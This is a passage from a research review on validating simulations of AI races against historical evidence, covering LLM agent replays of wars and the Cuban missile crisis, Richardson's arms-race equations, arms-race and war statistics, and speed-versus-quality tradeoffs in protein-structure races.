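Each country is an agent with a profile of its leadership, military strength, resources, history, policies and public morale. The simulation opens with a trigger, such as the assassination in 1914. In every round, each agent works out its likely allies and enemies and then chooses from a menu. It can wait, mobilise, declare war, send messages, or make and break agreements. A second agent, the "secretary", checks the choices for basic logic, so that a country can't accept an alliance nobody has offered.

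The researchers disguised the countries' names, slightly altered some facts and ran each scenario seven times with each of three models. After six rounds, they compared the results with Wikipedia-based lists of real events. The scores below are averages out of 100.

| Scenario | Model | Alliances | Declarations of war | Mobilisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First World War | GPT-4 | 77.8 | 54.6 | 92.1 |
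| | Claude 2 | 60.7 | 16.8 | 98.0 |
| | GPT-3.5 | 43.3 | 7.8 | 78.1 |
| Second World War | GPT-4 | 73.7 | 45.9 | 75.5 |
| | Claude 2 | 42.9 | 42.1 | 75.3 |
| | GPT-3.5 | 12.2 | 0.0 | 65.3 |
| Warring States | GPT-4 | 78.3 | – | 100.0 |
| | Claude 2 | 51.1 | – | 67.0 |
| | GPT-3.5 | 18.4 | – | 78.3 |

In all seven of GPT-4's replays of 1914, Austria-Hungary went to war with Serbia and Russia, and Germany went to war with Russia. France and Germany went to war in five runs, but Britain and Germany did so in only one. In another departure from history, Britain and France sided with Germany and Austria-Hungary against Russia and Serbia in one run.

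The scores for declarations of war are hard to interpret because the list of real wars is wrong. The score is the number of wars found in both the simulation and the list, as a percentage of the number found in either. Hua and colleagues say their comparison ends on 4 August 1914. Their list leaves out the war between Britain and Germany, which began that day, and includes two wars that formally began on 6 August, between Austria-Hungary and Russia and between Germany and Serbia. A run that matched history exactly up to 4 August would share three of six wars with the list and score 50, which is less than GPT-4's average.

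High mobilisation scores mean little without a baseline. In the 1914 scenario, seven of the eight countries historically mobilised, all but the United States. Predicting that every country would mobilise would therefore score 87.5, well above GPT-3.5 and not far below GPT-4. In the Warring States scenario, where all seven states mobilised, the same prediction would score 100.

The alliance score for the Warring States has a different problem because six rounds of simulated diplomacy can hardly represent 80 years. The simulation begins with the partition of the state of Jin, usually dated to 403 BC, but the researchers compare its alliances with a coalition from 323 BC.

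All the simulations of the world wars ended in a world war, but this is weak evidence of their accuracy. Even GPT-3.5 produced a world war, in one run by having Britain fight France and Serbia fight the United States. Since both of the real crises ended in war, a simulation that always produces war would get the outcome right every time. Zinnes made a similar point about her own data, warning that people may behave differently in crises that end peacefully. Replaying the Balkan crises of 1912 and 1913 could test whether the same system ever avoids a general war, since those crises involved many of the same governments and did not lead to one.

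Some of the agreement may also come from the country profiles. Hua and colleagues describe Germany before 1914 as an autocracy with a foreign policy "geared toward aggression and military expansion", and France as longing for revenge over Alsace-Lorraine. These are historians' explanations for the war. An agent given them at the start doesn't have to work out who its enemies are, so the replay partly tests whether a model can follow a summary written with hindsight.

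### A Cuban missile crisis with a director

In October 1962, the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba, and the two countries came close to war before the Soviet Union agreed to withdraw them. *From Script to Stage* (Guo, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) replays the 13 days of the crisis with a system modelled on film production. A "screenwriter" agent turns a request into an experimental script, "director" agents review it, and "actor" agents play it out. The researchers started with the request "I want to reproduce the Cuban Missile Crisis" and kept adjusting it in response to the results.

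Sentence-BERT, a program that compares the meanings of sentences, scored the similarity between the simulated leaders' decisions and the real ones at 53.5 out of 100. The language model GPT-5 mini scored it at 72.5. The simulation ended in a peaceful resolution with tense relations, as the real crisis did.

However, the director also introduces a "correction event" if the simulation departs from the storyline, so some of the agreement with history may come from these corrections and not from the actors' decisions. The brief rises in the probability of war on three of the simulated dates also coincided with events scheduled in advance. Running the same script without corrections would show how closely the actors follow history on their own.

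A second run suggests that the similarity scores depend little on the outcome. Guo and colleagues made Kennedy consistently hardline, and American and Soviet forces began fighting, yet the scores fell only to 50.9 and 66.3. Most of the similarity may come from the shared subject, since any two accounts of a confrontation over missiles in Cuba use much the same language. The researchers could have measured this effect by scoring the simulated decisions against the real ones in shuffled order, or against decisions from another Cold War crisis.

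This replay could not test whether competitors who fall behind take more risks, even though the crisis is a promising case. Many historians think Khrushchev sent missiles to Cuba partly because the Soviet Union was far behind in missiles that could reach the United States. But the simulation begins after the missiles have arrived, so it leaves out that decision. The script also sets each leader's tolerance for risk separately from each country's nuclear strength, so a researcher who gives a weak country a reckless leader assumes the relationship being tested. A suitable replay would begin months earlier, leave the leaders' attitudes to risk unspecified, and vary only the size of the American lead.

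The same applies to 1914, when German leaders feared that Russia's army would soon outgrow theirs. To test whether that fear made them more willing to risk war, researchers would have to tell some players in a replay that Russia was catching up and others that it wasn't. WarAgent's profile of Britain gives the country's army, navy, population and economy at a single date, which doesn't show which countries are becoming stronger relative to the others.

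### Why new names are not enough

As Wu and colleagues warned, a language model may recognise a past event despite changed names and recall the outcome. WarAgent's Britain, for example, is a small island with many colonies, 46 million people and a navy larger than the next two combined. Few countries in history fit that description, so a model could recognise Britain under another name.

A model can also be influenced by an event without identifying it. After training on many accounts of the July crisis, it may have learned that an assassination leads to an ultimatum, and an ultimatum to mobilisation. It could then continue this pattern without being able to name the source. Asking the model whether it recognises the crisis would miss this kind of memory, and the model may not answer accurately. Researchers also can't use Green's remedy of dropping the participants who knew the answer, because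 all runs of a model share the same training.

Hua and colleagues ran two tests of whether the model was relying on memorised history. In the first, they gave GPT-3.5 extra training on 108 examples describing a world in which Austria-Hungary never declared war and the First World War never happened. If the model had been relying on memory, they expected at least some simulations to become peaceful. A world war still broke out in the simulations, and they concluded that the results may not depend on memorised history.

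This is weak evidence, partly because GPT-3.5 had reproduced the real declarations of war so badly that there was little sign of memory to remove. The examples also used the real names while the simulation used disguised ones, so the new facts would not have affected the model if it didn't recognise the disguised crisis. Even if it did, 108 examples may not have outweighed the rest of its training data. The extra training also seems to have damaged the model's reasoning, which makes a before-and-after comparison less reliable.

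In the second test, the researchers restored the real names and told the agents to follow the historical record. All three models then did very well on alliances and mobilisation by the second round, so even the weakest model knew the history and was not simply reciting it in the disguised version. But GPT-4's better results remain ambiguous, because a more capable model is better both at working out who a country's natural allies are and at seeing through a disguise. Since the test changed both the names and the instructions, it doesn't show how much of the difference came from the disguise. Restoring the names without telling the agents to follow history would show this.

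### Keeping the outcome out of the test

**Altered facts.** The researcher can change a fact important enough that the remembered outcome should no longer follow. In a replay of 1914, for example, Russia might have no interest in Serbia. If the agents still start a world war, they are probably repeating history or responding to some other feature of the game. WarAgent's changes were deliberately too small to affect the course of events, so the historical answer remained the right one. Guo and colleagues made a larger change by making Kennedy a hardliner, and the outcome changed. However, there is no record of what a hardline Kennedy would have caused, so altered facts can reveal that a simulation is insensitive to its conditions but can't confirm that it responds correctly.

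A model is less likely to have memorised a dispute that few people wrote about. For example, Green studied a pay grievance at a New Zealand students' association, which he had to reconstruct by interviewing the three main people involved. But publishing a good test case tends to make it less useful for testing later models. Green's article reports on the dispute and he put his materials online, so newer models may have been trained on both.

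Obscurity also makes it harder to know what each side believed. Zinnes could study 1914 because the new governments in Germany, Austria and Russia published documents to discredit their predecessors, and Britain and France then felt obliged to publish theirs. Few crises have left such a full record, and the ones that have are usually famous. Researchers could look for well-documented crises whose records have stayed in the archives, but they would then have to keep their reconstructions private.

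A model whose training data ended in June 1914 could not have read how the July crisis turned out. Such a model would be the most direct stand-in for a leader of the time, but researchers would need to check the dates of its training texts carefully, since a letter from 1913 may come from a later edition with an introduction that mentions the war. Examples written today can also introduce later knowledge if researchers use them to train the model to hold conversations.

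The historical model would also probably be less capable than today's leading models, because much less text exists from before 1914 than they learn from. Its training data would include newspapers and books but few of the secret telegrams on which ministers relied. A convincing replay of 1914 would validate that model, but it would not show that a modern model, with different training and abilities, can represent governments in an AI race.

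Researchers can test a modern model on an outcome it hasn't read about by choosing a crisis that began after its training ended. They have to prevent it from searching the internet and use a fixed version of the model, because later updates may add recent events. They should also write the briefing before they know the outcome, because otherwise they might emphasise the facts that turned out to matter.

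The main difficulty is finding enough cases. If a simulation predicted the right outcome 62% of the time, like Green's role-players, researchers would need roughly 15 crises to show that it did better than random guessing that is right 28% of the time. They would need more than 130 to show that it beat a baseline that is right half the time, and always predicting no major war is a harder baseline still, because most crises end without one. Before they had collected that many crises, they would probably be using newer models, whose training data included the earlier ones.

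## Fitting arms-race models to military spending and war records

Well-documented crises are scarce, but governments publish military budgets every year, and some rivalries last for decades. Researchers have used these budget records to test mathematical models of arms races, in which hostile powers compete to acquire military capability. They have also compared lists of arms races with lists of wars to see how often arms races lead to war.

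### Richardson's equations

The best-known model comes from Lewis Fry Richardson, a British physicist and Quaker who began writing equations for the causes of war while serving in an ambulance unit in the First World War. Countries A and B have arms *x* and *y*, which change over time as follows:

d*x*/d*t* = *ky* − *ax* + *g*

d*y*/d*t* = *lx* − *by* + *h*

The left side of the first equation is the rate at which A's arms grow. A builds faster the more arms B has, and the reaction coefficient *k* sets how strongly A responds. A builds more slowly the more arms it already has, because they are a burden to pay for. The strength of this effect is set by *a*, which Richardson called the fatigue coefficient. The constant *g* is A's standing grievance, which leads it to arm regardless of how many arms either side has. The parameters *l*, *b* and *h* play the same roles for B.

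Such a race settles down if each round of reactions is smaller than the last. If A permanently adds one unit of arms, B ends up adding *l*/*b* units in response, because B's growth stops when *by* = *lx* + *h*. A then adds *k*/*a* units for each of those, or *kl*/*ab* in total. With positive fatigue on both sides, the arms therefore approach an equilibrium when *ab* > *kl*. If *kl* > *ab*, the rounds keep growing. One country can react strongly without causing a runaway race, as long as the other reacts weakly enough.

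In this example, both countries start with 20 units, a fatigue of 0.2 and a grievance of 5. If their reaction coefficients are 0.1, *ab* (0.04) is greater than *kl* (0.01), so the race is stable. Each country adds 0.1 × 20 − 0.2 × 20 + 5 = 3 units in the first year. If the coefficients are 0.3, *kl* rises to 0.09, so the race is unstable, and each country adds 7 units in the first year.

| Year | Arms of each country, reaction 0.1 | Arms of each country, reaction 0.3 |
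|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 20 |
| 1 | 23 | 27 |
| 5 | 32 | 63 |
| 10 | 40 | 132 |
| 20 | 46 | 421 |

The stable race levels off at 50. The unstable one grows without limit, which real budgets can't do, so something outside the equations has to end it. Richardson thought war could end it, although the model doesn't include a decision to fight.

Smith (2020) notes in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model* that adding a country can also make a stable arms race unstable. If each country has a fatigue coefficient of 0.2 and a reaction coefficient of 0.15 to each rival, any two countries would reach an equilibrium. Three would not, because each country's combined reaction to its two rivals would be 0.3, which exceeds its fatigue. This matters for AI races, which usually have more than two competitors.

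Richardson wrote that his equations describe "what people would do if they did not stop to think", so they are a useful baseline for simulations whose players are meant to reason about their decisions.

### Estimating the equations from spending data

A researcher who wants to estimate A's coefficients first replaces continuous growth with yearly changes. One common version is

*x*ₜ − *x*ₜ₋₁ = *ky*ₜ₋₁ − *ax*ₜ₋₁ + *g* + error

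where *t* is the year and the error covers everything the model leaves out. Suppose that three years of an invented rivalry look like this:

| A's arms | B's arms | A's increase over the next year |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 5 |
| 50 | 60 | 7 |
| 60 | 60 | 4 |

Only B's arms differ between the first two rows. When B has ten more units, A adds 2 more, so *k* is 0.2. Only A's arms differ between the last two rows. When A has ten more units, it adds 3 fewer, so *a* is 0.3. With these values, the first row gives a *g* of 10. Real data are noisy, so researchers use regression to find the coefficients that best fit decades of such rows. But rivals' arms tend to grow together, and there are few years in which one side's arms changed while the other's stayed the same, so it is hard to separate the effects of each side's arms.

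The researcher also has to decide how to measure arms. Smith's options include the logarithm of military spending, its share of national income and the number of warheads. Spending doesn't directly measure military capability, and comparisons between countries depend on the exchange rate. The researcher must also choose how many years a country takes to react and whether to control for national income, since richer countries can afford more arms.

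Here too, modellers have so many choices that they can easily pick a favourable test, and a failed test is hard to interpret. Even a well-estimated coefficient can have several meanings. Smith points out that *a* could represent fatigue, how fast a country moves towards a planned level of arms, or bureaucratic inertia. All three would produce the same equation, but a treaty would affect them differently.

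Richardson tested his model on the military spending of the two European alliances from 1908 to 1914. Their combined spending grew exponentially, as it would in an unstable race, and he took this as support for the model. However, pressure from each alliance's own arms industry could have produced the same growth without either side reacting to the other.

### What the estimates show

In *The Econometrics of Military Arms Races* (2007), a review of this literature, Dunne and Smith conclude that the coefficients are unlikely to stay constant over time and that two countries can't be studied without their wider strategic setting. Smith later summarized the evidence for stable Richardson-type equations as limited.

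*Determining Military Expenditures* (Dunne, Perlo-Freeman and Smith, 2009) reports that even for the Cold War race between the United States and the Soviet Union, results are ambiguous and depend on the exact equation. It describes India and Pakistan as one of the few pairs for which researchers have found consistent evidence of a race. But it also cites an alternative analysis by the political scientist Ido Oren, based on the level of hostility between the two countries, in which the apparent race disappears.

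Smith reports that India and Pakistan's military spending fitted a stable action-reaction process from 1962 to 1997, but that the process seems to have broken down at about the time both countries went nuclear. A model calibrated on those 35 years would have failed out of sample just when a new technology changed what the rivals were competing over. Such a change could easily occur in an AI race.

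Dunne, Perlo-Freeman and Smith also looked for reactions across many countries at once, using spending data for 1988 to 2003. Rivals' spending had only a small and statistically insignificant effect on a country's own spending. When they excluded most members of NATO and the Warsaw Pact, a country's spending had a strong positive relationship with total spending in its "security web", the neighbours and other powers that can affect its security. This may mean that governments keep up with the region as a whole more than with a particular enemy. A simulation with only two players could therefore attribute to rivalry spending that is driven by the wider security environment.

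### Why two series can rise together

Suppose one country raises its military budget by 3% a year and another by 5%, each because its economy is growing. Over 30 years the correlation between the two budgets will be above 0.99, although neither government responded to the other. Any two quantities with steady upward trends will be similarly correlated.

Removing a steady trend doesn't always solve the problem. Each year's budget may build on the last, so that every increase or cut carries forward. Two unrelated series of this kind often drift in the same direction for years, and an ordinary regression will then show a significant relationship much more often than it should. More data won't necessarily help because, as Dunne and colleagues explain, the estimated coefficient remains random instead of converging on a true value as years are added.

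The usual check is whether the series are cointegrated, meaning that some fixed combination of them keeps returning to a stable level. For example, one country's spending might always drift back to about twice the other's. Cointegration makes coincidence a less likely explanation, but it doesn't show who was reacting to whom. Both might be following a third country, or only one might be adjusting.

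Researchers had tried many times to find an arms race between Greece and Turkey. *Is there an arms race between Greece and Turkey?* (Dunne, Nikolaidou and Smith, 2005) found some form of cointegration in the two countries' military spending, but not the kind that Richardson's model requires. Their budgets were connected, but there was no clear evidence that each country was arming in response to the other.

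A researcher can also test whether an unexpected jump in one country's spending comes before an unusually large increase in the other's. Even this test can mislead when governments act on expectations. If Pakistan learns that India plans to buy aircraft and buys its own first, Pakistan's purchase appears in the data before the Indian purchase it was responding to. Smith, Dunne and Nikolaidou (2000) examine this problem in *The econometrics of arms races*.

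Similarly, if two AI developers both double their spending on computing, they may be racing each other, or they may both be responding to cheaper chips and growing customer demand. Reproducing the rise in both budgets is therefore not enough to show that a simulation's players respond to rivals as real developers do.

### Whether arms races lead to war

Richardson counted 84 wars between 1820 and 1929 and found that historians mentioned an arms race before only ten of them. That suggests most wars can start without an arms race, but it doesn't show whether a race makes war more likely. To find out, a researcher also has to count the races that didn't end in war.

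Wallace (1979), in *Arms Races and Escalation*, classified serious disputes between major powers by whether an arms race had come before them and whether they became wars. In *Arms Races and Escalation: A Closer Look*, Diehl (1983) tried to replicate the study using disputes from 1816 to 1970 and got a very different result.

| | Wallace: arms race | Wallace: no race | Diehl: arms race | Diehl: no race |
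|---|---|---|---|---|
| War | 23 | 3 | 3 | 10 |
| No war | 5 | 68 | 9 | 64 |
| **Share ending in war** | **82%** | **4%** | **25%** | **14%** |

The difference arose partly because Wallace and Diehl defined a race differently. Wallace fitted smooth curves to each country's military spending and multiplied the two growth rates. This product can be high even if only one side is arming rapidly. Growth of 50% on one side and 2% on the other gives 100, the same as 10% on both sides. Diehl instead required each side's average growth over a set period to pass a threshold.

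The other was the definition of a case. Wallace split disputes with several participants into pairs of countries, so a war of two powers against three could count as six wars. Much of his evidence came from the two world wars, and he counted the Soviet Union's attack on Japan in 1945 separately, though the Second World War had begun years earlier. Diehl kept each dispute whole. Suppose one of the three wars he found after arms races had been fought by two powers against three, with a race between every opposing pair. Splitting it into pairs would have changed his result from 3 wars in 12 disputes (25%) to 8 in 17 (47%). It would also have made the result look more certain than it was, since the six pairs would not have gone to war independently.

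A third analysis, by Mike Horn, also kept disputes whole but used a different threshold and longer periods. Morrow (1989) reports in *A Twist of Truth* that Horn found up to 9 of 15 six-year races (60%) ended in war, and 6 of 13 twelve-year races. Horn and Diehl used the same set of disputes and neither split them into pairs, so the gap between Horn's 60% and Diehl's 25% must come mainly from how they defined a race.

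Diehl concluded that there was no apparent relationship between arms races and escalation, even after controlling for one-sided build-ups and for differences between centuries. Yet his table shows a slight link, with the share of disputes that became wars nearly twice as high after a race. He notes that almost 77% of the wars had no race before them, but this doesn't count against a link, because 86% of all the disputes had none either. With only 12 races, even a true doubling of the risk would usually fail to reach statistical significance, so his data can't distinguish a moderate effect from none.

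In *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation*, Sample (1997) combined the competing definitions of races with different sets of disputes. She found a positive and significant relationship between races and war in every combination, and removing the disputed pairs from the world wars made little difference. When she applied Diehl's index to a larger set of disputes between major states, 14 of 53 disputes after a race became wars (26%), compared with 17 of 204 without one (8%). If races and wars were unrelated, a difference this large would arise by chance about three times in ten thousand, assuming the disputes were independent. Diehl's definition of a race is therefore compatible with a clear link once there are enough cases.

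Sample also found that many of the races that Wallace and Diehl had both counted as peaceful were between countries that went to war with each other within five years. Researchers therefore also have to choose how long to look for a war before coding a race as peaceful. A longer period will also capture more wars among disputes without arms races, so a fair comparison has to use the same period for both groups.

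Even Sample's result doesn't show that arming causes war. In *When Are Arms Races Dangerous?*, Glaser argues that a build-up can be a state's best response to a dangerous situation, in which case the danger may explain both the arms and the war. Consider a hypothetical set of 500 disputes, 100 between bitter enemies and 400 between milder rivals, in which half of the bitter disputes and a tenth of the mild ones follow an arms race. Suppose 30% of the bitter disputes and 5% of the mild ones become wars, whether or not the countries had been arming. Then 17 of the 90 disputes that followed a race would become wars (19%), compared with 33 of the other 410 (8%). Races would seem to more than double the risk of war, even though they had no effect.

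Governments may also arm because they already expect a war. In *Reconfiguring the Arms Race-War Debate*, Crescenzi and Diehl (1998) responded to Sample by calling for tests of whether the relationship between arms races and war is direct, indirect or spurious. Comparing only countries with similar levels of hostility would be a start, but hostility is hard to measure separately from arming because governments judge each other's intentions partly by their weapons.

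As Morrow points out, Wallace's data also omit any arms race that never produced a serious dispute, because Wallace began with disputes and then looked for races. Diehl and Sample studied disputes too. Such data can show whether a confrontation is more dangerous after a build-up, but not how often arms races end in war. They probably also make races look more dangerous than they are.

### What the record can test in an AI-race simulation

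If simulated states or companies speed up in response to each other, researchers can fit Richardson's equations to the simulated data as they do to real budgets. Reactions in the historical data are usually weaker, less regular or harder to detect than they would be if each side matched every increase by its rival in full, year after year. Designers whose simulated players behave that way would therefore need a reason to expect AI developers to react more strongly than India and Pakistan did. The record is evidence against treating strong, constant reactions as normal among rivals, although it doesn't establish one correct value for *k*.

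Simulations that include war can be compared with the studies of disputes. Payne's nuclear crisis games didn't vary whether the two powers had been building up their arms beforehand, but researchers could add a build-up to some games at random and measure its effect on escalation. That effect shouldn't be judged against Sample's threefold difference, which may partly reflect hostility that led to both arming and war. Random assignment removes that influence. To reproduce the historical comparison, a simulation would have to let the players decide whether to arm, in rivalries of varying hostility.

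Spending records can test only half of the claim that competitors who fall behind take more risks with safety. In Richardson's model, if both countries have the same coefficients, the difference in their yearly growth is

−(*k* + *a*)(*x* − *y*)

The country with fewer arms therefore builds faster, even in a runaway race. But this is also true when *k* is zero, because each country then moves towards the same level on its own. So a country that catches up may not be reacting to the leader. A larger budget shows greater effort, but we can't tell from it whether a government skipped tests or deployed a weapon too early.

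Richardson's equations also describe a race that no side can win by finishing first, whereas in Armstrong and colleagues' model of a race to build the first AI, one team wins and the others get nothing for coming close. If the winner of an AI race gained a lasting advantage, a competitor might speed up sharply near the end, give up when too far behind, or attack before its rival could finish. Decades of military budgets from rivalries without such a prize can't show which of these would happen, or at what point.

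Software creates a different problem, because the model assumes that a large stock of arms makes further growth harder. Warships need crews and repairs, but a developer can copy a finished AI system cheaply and use it to help build the next one. This could make the coefficient *a* negative, so that progress would accelerate even with no rival, and an accelerating AI programme would not be evidence of a race. Smith discusses an argument by the economists Dagobert Brito and Michael Intriligator that military technologies with increasing returns, where each addition makes the next more productive, should end the use of Richardson's approach. Such a race can have several equilibria, and arms control might move it from a high equilibrium to a low one. The leader's advantage in its chosen technology also tends to grow, which gives the others a reason to compete by different means.

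A developer can even add to its own stock by stealing a rival's software or learning from published research. The regression would count this as a reaction, even if the developer had made no extra effort. Dunne and Smith had already warned that researchers concentrate on races in which both sides accumulate the same weapons, because these are easier to estimate. They added that races over quality between unlike opponents may matter more. Races to be first with a new technology, such as the atomic bomb, are more like an AI race in this respect, but they leave no long series of comparable budgets to fit these equations to.

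## Testing race models on past technology competitions

Races to be first have shorter records than military spending rivalries, but some are more detailed. Structural biology, the study of the shapes of proteins and other large molecules, provides the closest measured analogue to the choice between speed and safety. Teams often work on the same protein without knowing it, the first to publish gets more of the credit, and a public database scores the quality of each team's work.

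### Competition and rushed science

Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, model two scientists who may be working on the same project. Each decides how much to invest in getting started, and a scientist who succeeds then chooses how long to work before publishing. More time improves the result, but it also gives the rival more time to publish first. Neither knows whether or when the other started. A scientist chooses the working time *m* that maximises

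e^(−*rm*) × *P* × *Q*(*m*) × [*πθ*₁ + (1 − *π*)*θ*₂]

Here *P* is the project's potential, *Q*(*m*) is the quality reached after time *m*, *r* is the rate at which credit loses value with delay, and *π* is the probability of finishing first. The first and second teams receive shares *θ*₁ and *θ*₂ of the project's value. Working longer raises *Q* but lowers *π*. The model predicts that scientists work faster and produce lower-quality work when they are more likely to have a rival. Important projects attract more rivals, so they should be the most rushed.

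Hill and Stein tested this on 20,434 structures in the Protein Data Bank, each the first of its kind. They estimated a protein's potential by predicting its citations from facts known in advance, such as the organism it came from and how many papers already discussed it. They counted a race when the losing team had deposited its structure before the database released the winner's. They measured speed as the time from collecting X-ray data to depositing the structure, which leaves out the often slow work of growing crystals.

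Their quality index combines three measures: how detailed the X-ray data are, how well the proposed shape fits data held back for checking, and how many of its angles are unrealistic. The database calculates or validates all three, so researchers can't inflate them. No comparable index exists for AI developers' safety work.

Proteins at the 90th percentile of potential were in a race about 10% of the time, compared with 6% for those at the 10th percentile. Teams also solved the high-potential proteins faster and less well. But these proteins might be harder to solve, so Hill and Stein compared ordinary laboratories with structural genomics groups, which are publicly funded teams whose mission is to solve a wide variety of proteins. These groups publish papers on only 19% of their structures, compared with 83% for other laboratories, so they have less reason to worry about coming first.

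| High-potential proteins compared with low-potential ones | Ordinary laboratories | Ordinary laboratories, relative to structural genomics groups |
|---|---|---|
| Working time | 2.5 months shorter | over 4 months shorter |
| Quality, in standard deviations | 0.7 lower | 0.4 lower |

If difficulty affects both kinds of team equally, the last column isolates the effect of competition. Other checks support this reading. Adjusting for the size of the protein changed the quality estimate by only about 10%. Lead researchers also did worse work on their more important proteins than on their others, so the pattern isn't just due to careless people choosing prominent projects.

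Hill and Stein also ran a survey experiment with 309 structural biologists. Those who read that a rival was very likely said they would finish a project in 11 months, while those who read that a rival was unlikely said 17 months. But their score for planned quality checks fell by only 3.4%. The answers are hypothetical, and only about one in ten of the biologists contacted replied.

The causal interpretation could be wrong because the structural genomics groups differ in more than their incentives. They have larger teams, work on smaller proteins and choose their own targets. If they tend to abandon important proteins that prove difficult, their remaining work on important proteins will look better than it should, which would bias the comparison.

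However, structures in races were only 0.018 standard deviations lower in quality than other structures. Hill and Stein argue that recorded races are a poor measure of the threat that scientists perceive, so they also compare human proteins with those of other species. Human proteins were 3.3 percentage points more likely to be in a race, and their structures were about 0.2 standard deviations lower in quality. If this difference is scaled up to a protein that is certain to be in a race, the fall in quality becomes seven standard deviations, which is hard to believe. If human proteins instead raised the perceived threat by 15 percentage points, the scaled effect would be about 1.6 standard deviations. The evidence that competition lowers quality is therefore fairly good, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

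Later teams eventually recovered most of the lost quality, with the first improvement coming after about three years on average. They usually had to repeat the whole experiment, at roughly $120,000 per structure. Hill and Stein estimate that racing has cost $1.5 billion to $8.8 billion in total since 1971. The top figure includes every repeated structure, even those that brought no improvement, so the lower half of the range seems more plausible.

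To compare a simulation with these results, a modeller can hide the simulated developers' progress from each other, raise the perceived chance of a rival from below 10% to above 90%, and measure how much the developers shorten their work. The biologists' answers suggest a reduction of about a third. A simulation in which developers abandon all testing as soon as a rival appears would differ greatly from the closest available data. But modellers can't use the study to test whether falling behind makes competitors take more risks, because the teams didn't know who was ahead.

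### What coming second costs

In many AI-race models, the winner gets everything. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, for instance, the losing teams never finish an AI. *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2025) measured what the losers received in 1,611 races to determine protein structures. In these races, both teams had completed their structures before either could see the other's.

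In one race, a team at Leiden University collected its X-ray data seven months before a team at the University of California, Irvine, but Irvine deposited its structure one week before Leiden did. Irvine's paper appeared in *Science* and received 52 citations in five years. Leiden's appeared in a less prominent journal and received 39, which was 43% of the two papers' combined citations.

That result was typical. On average, losing papers received 21% fewer citations than winning ones, or 44% of the combined total. They were about 20% less likely to appear in a top-ten journal, but only 2.6 percentage points less likely to be published at all. Reputation could outweigh being first. When a little-known laboratory beat a prominent one, it received only 46% of the citations.

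The penalty extended to the losing scientists' other work, which received 20% fewer citations over the next five years, or 34% fewer for scientists early in their careers. The comparison leaves out teams that gave up before depositing anything. Even so, finishing second has substantial value.

Scientists think coming second is much worse than it is. Hill and Stein asked 822 structural biologists about a hypothetical project and compared their answers with the database:

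| | Scientists' estimate | Actual figure |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of being beaten between submission and publication | 27% | 3% |
| Chance that a beaten project is still published | 67% | 85% |
| Citations lost compared with the winner | 59% | 21% |

Only 9% of the people contacted took part, and those who worry about being beaten may have been more likely to answer. But the gaps are large, and they matter for any model in which competitors respond to the size of the prize. How much they matter can be calculated in a simplified version of Hill and Stein's model, where quality after *m* years is 1 − e^(−*m*), credit loses value at 10% a year, and a rival is certain to be in the race and may have started up to a year earlier or later. If the two shares of credit, *θ*₁ and *θ*₂, add up to 1, equilibrium quality is 1/(1.1 + *θ*₁ − *θ*₂).

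| Division of credit | First team's share | Second team's share | Working time | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rival | – | – | 29 months | 0.91 |
| As measured | 56% | 44% | 21 months | 0.82 |
| As scientists believe | 71% | 29% | 13 months | 0.66 |
| Winner takes all | 100% | 0% | 8 months | 0.48 |

The working times are only illustrative, but a modeller who assumed that the winner takes all would greatly overstate the rush. Using the measured rewards would understate it, because scientists act on what they believe the rewards are. Nobody has measured the real or believed value of second place for AI developers, which is another reason to vary it in simulations.

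### Whether leaders or followers push harder

Economists have built many models of patent races, in which companies compete to invent something first. Hill and Stein note that some of these models predict that a follower will keep a steady pace, others that it will speed up to overtake the leader, and others that it will drop out. The prediction depends on assumptions such as whether the race has several stages and what the competitors know about each other. Followers in a simulation may therefore behave as they do only because of such an assumption. Few researchers have tested patent race models on real companies.

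*Racing To Invest?* (Cockburn and Henderson, 1994) tested for racing using internal records from ten major drug companies, broken down by research programme. If the companies were racing, an increase in one company's investment should have affected its rivals' investment. But after adjusting for changes in scientific opportunity, the paper found only a weak correlation between rivals' investments. The adjustment matters because, as with military budgets, companies' investments can all rise for a shared reason, such as a promising discovery.

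This is evidence against a simple race in which every company matches its rivals. It doesn't rule out racing altogether, because some companies might speed up in response to a rival's investment while others give up, and the two reactions would partly cancel out. The correlation also doesn't show whether leaders or followers put in more effort.

The economist Josh Lerner addressed that question in a 1997 study of companies that made computer disk drives between 1971 and 1988. He measured progress by how densely a drive could store data. Companies behind the leader were more likely to innovate than the leader itself, which fits the idea that falling behind makes competitors try harder. But followers can copy what the leader has shown to work. As in Richardson's equations, then, catching up need not be a reaction to the rival.

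Storage density also doesn't show whether followers took more risks, for example by selling drives they had barely tested. To test the claim about safety, a researcher would need failure rates or testing records for each drive, and the maker's position in the race when it decided to release the drive.

Some evidence from the protein races points the other way. Hill and Stein also looked at teams that had collected their data but not yet deposited a structure when a rival's came out. These teams took 1.4 years longer to finish than teams beaten after depositing. They added more structures to their papers, wrote more about what the protein does, and more often used a similar known structure to help solve their own. So when these scientists learned they had lost, they typically slowed down and broadened the project.

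This sample includes only teams that carried on. Their situation also differed from that of the disk-drive companies, which could still overtake the leader with their next product. Followers may push harder when first place is still available and change course when it isn't. That would fit the model by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, in which a laggard cuts corners only if the leader is within reach. It might also help explain why laboratory evidence on falling behind is so mixed, though the race game wasn't designed to test this.

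The Protein Data Bank could provide a better test. In the early decades of structural biology, scientists often announced that they had crystallised a protein, and by custom others then left them to solve its structure. The custom broke down as the field grew. A researcher could look for teams that kept working on a protein after a rival's announcement, and would therefore have known they were behind. The database now scores the quality of old structures as well as new ones, so the researcher could compare these teams' structures with their other work. There may be too few such cases, but they would show both a team's position in the race and the care it took, which existing studies record separately.

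### Races that only one side was running

Disk drive makers could buy and examine a rival's product, while governments developing secret weapons often had to guess whether a rival was racing at all. *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’* (Haydn Belfield and Christian Ruhl, Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2022) describes two American efforts that were based on wrong guesses.

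Many of the scientists who pressed for an American atomic bomb feared that Germany would build one first. According to Belfield and Ruhl, Hitler decided against an all-out effort in June 1942. His armaments minister, Albert Speer, and German physicists thought a bomb would take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and the materials and workers were needed elsewhere. The historian Mark Walker, who studied the German programme's records, attributes the main decision to the army's weapons office, which concluded a few months earlier that a bomb could not be ready in time. On either account, Germany continued modest research while the United States built an industry that cost 0.4% of its GDP in 1944.

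A simulation with two racing players could reproduce the spending, the urgency and even the date of the first test in the American atomic bomb project, but it would still be wrong about Germany. Comparing it with only the American record wouldn't reveal the mistake, so the researcher has to check the German record too.

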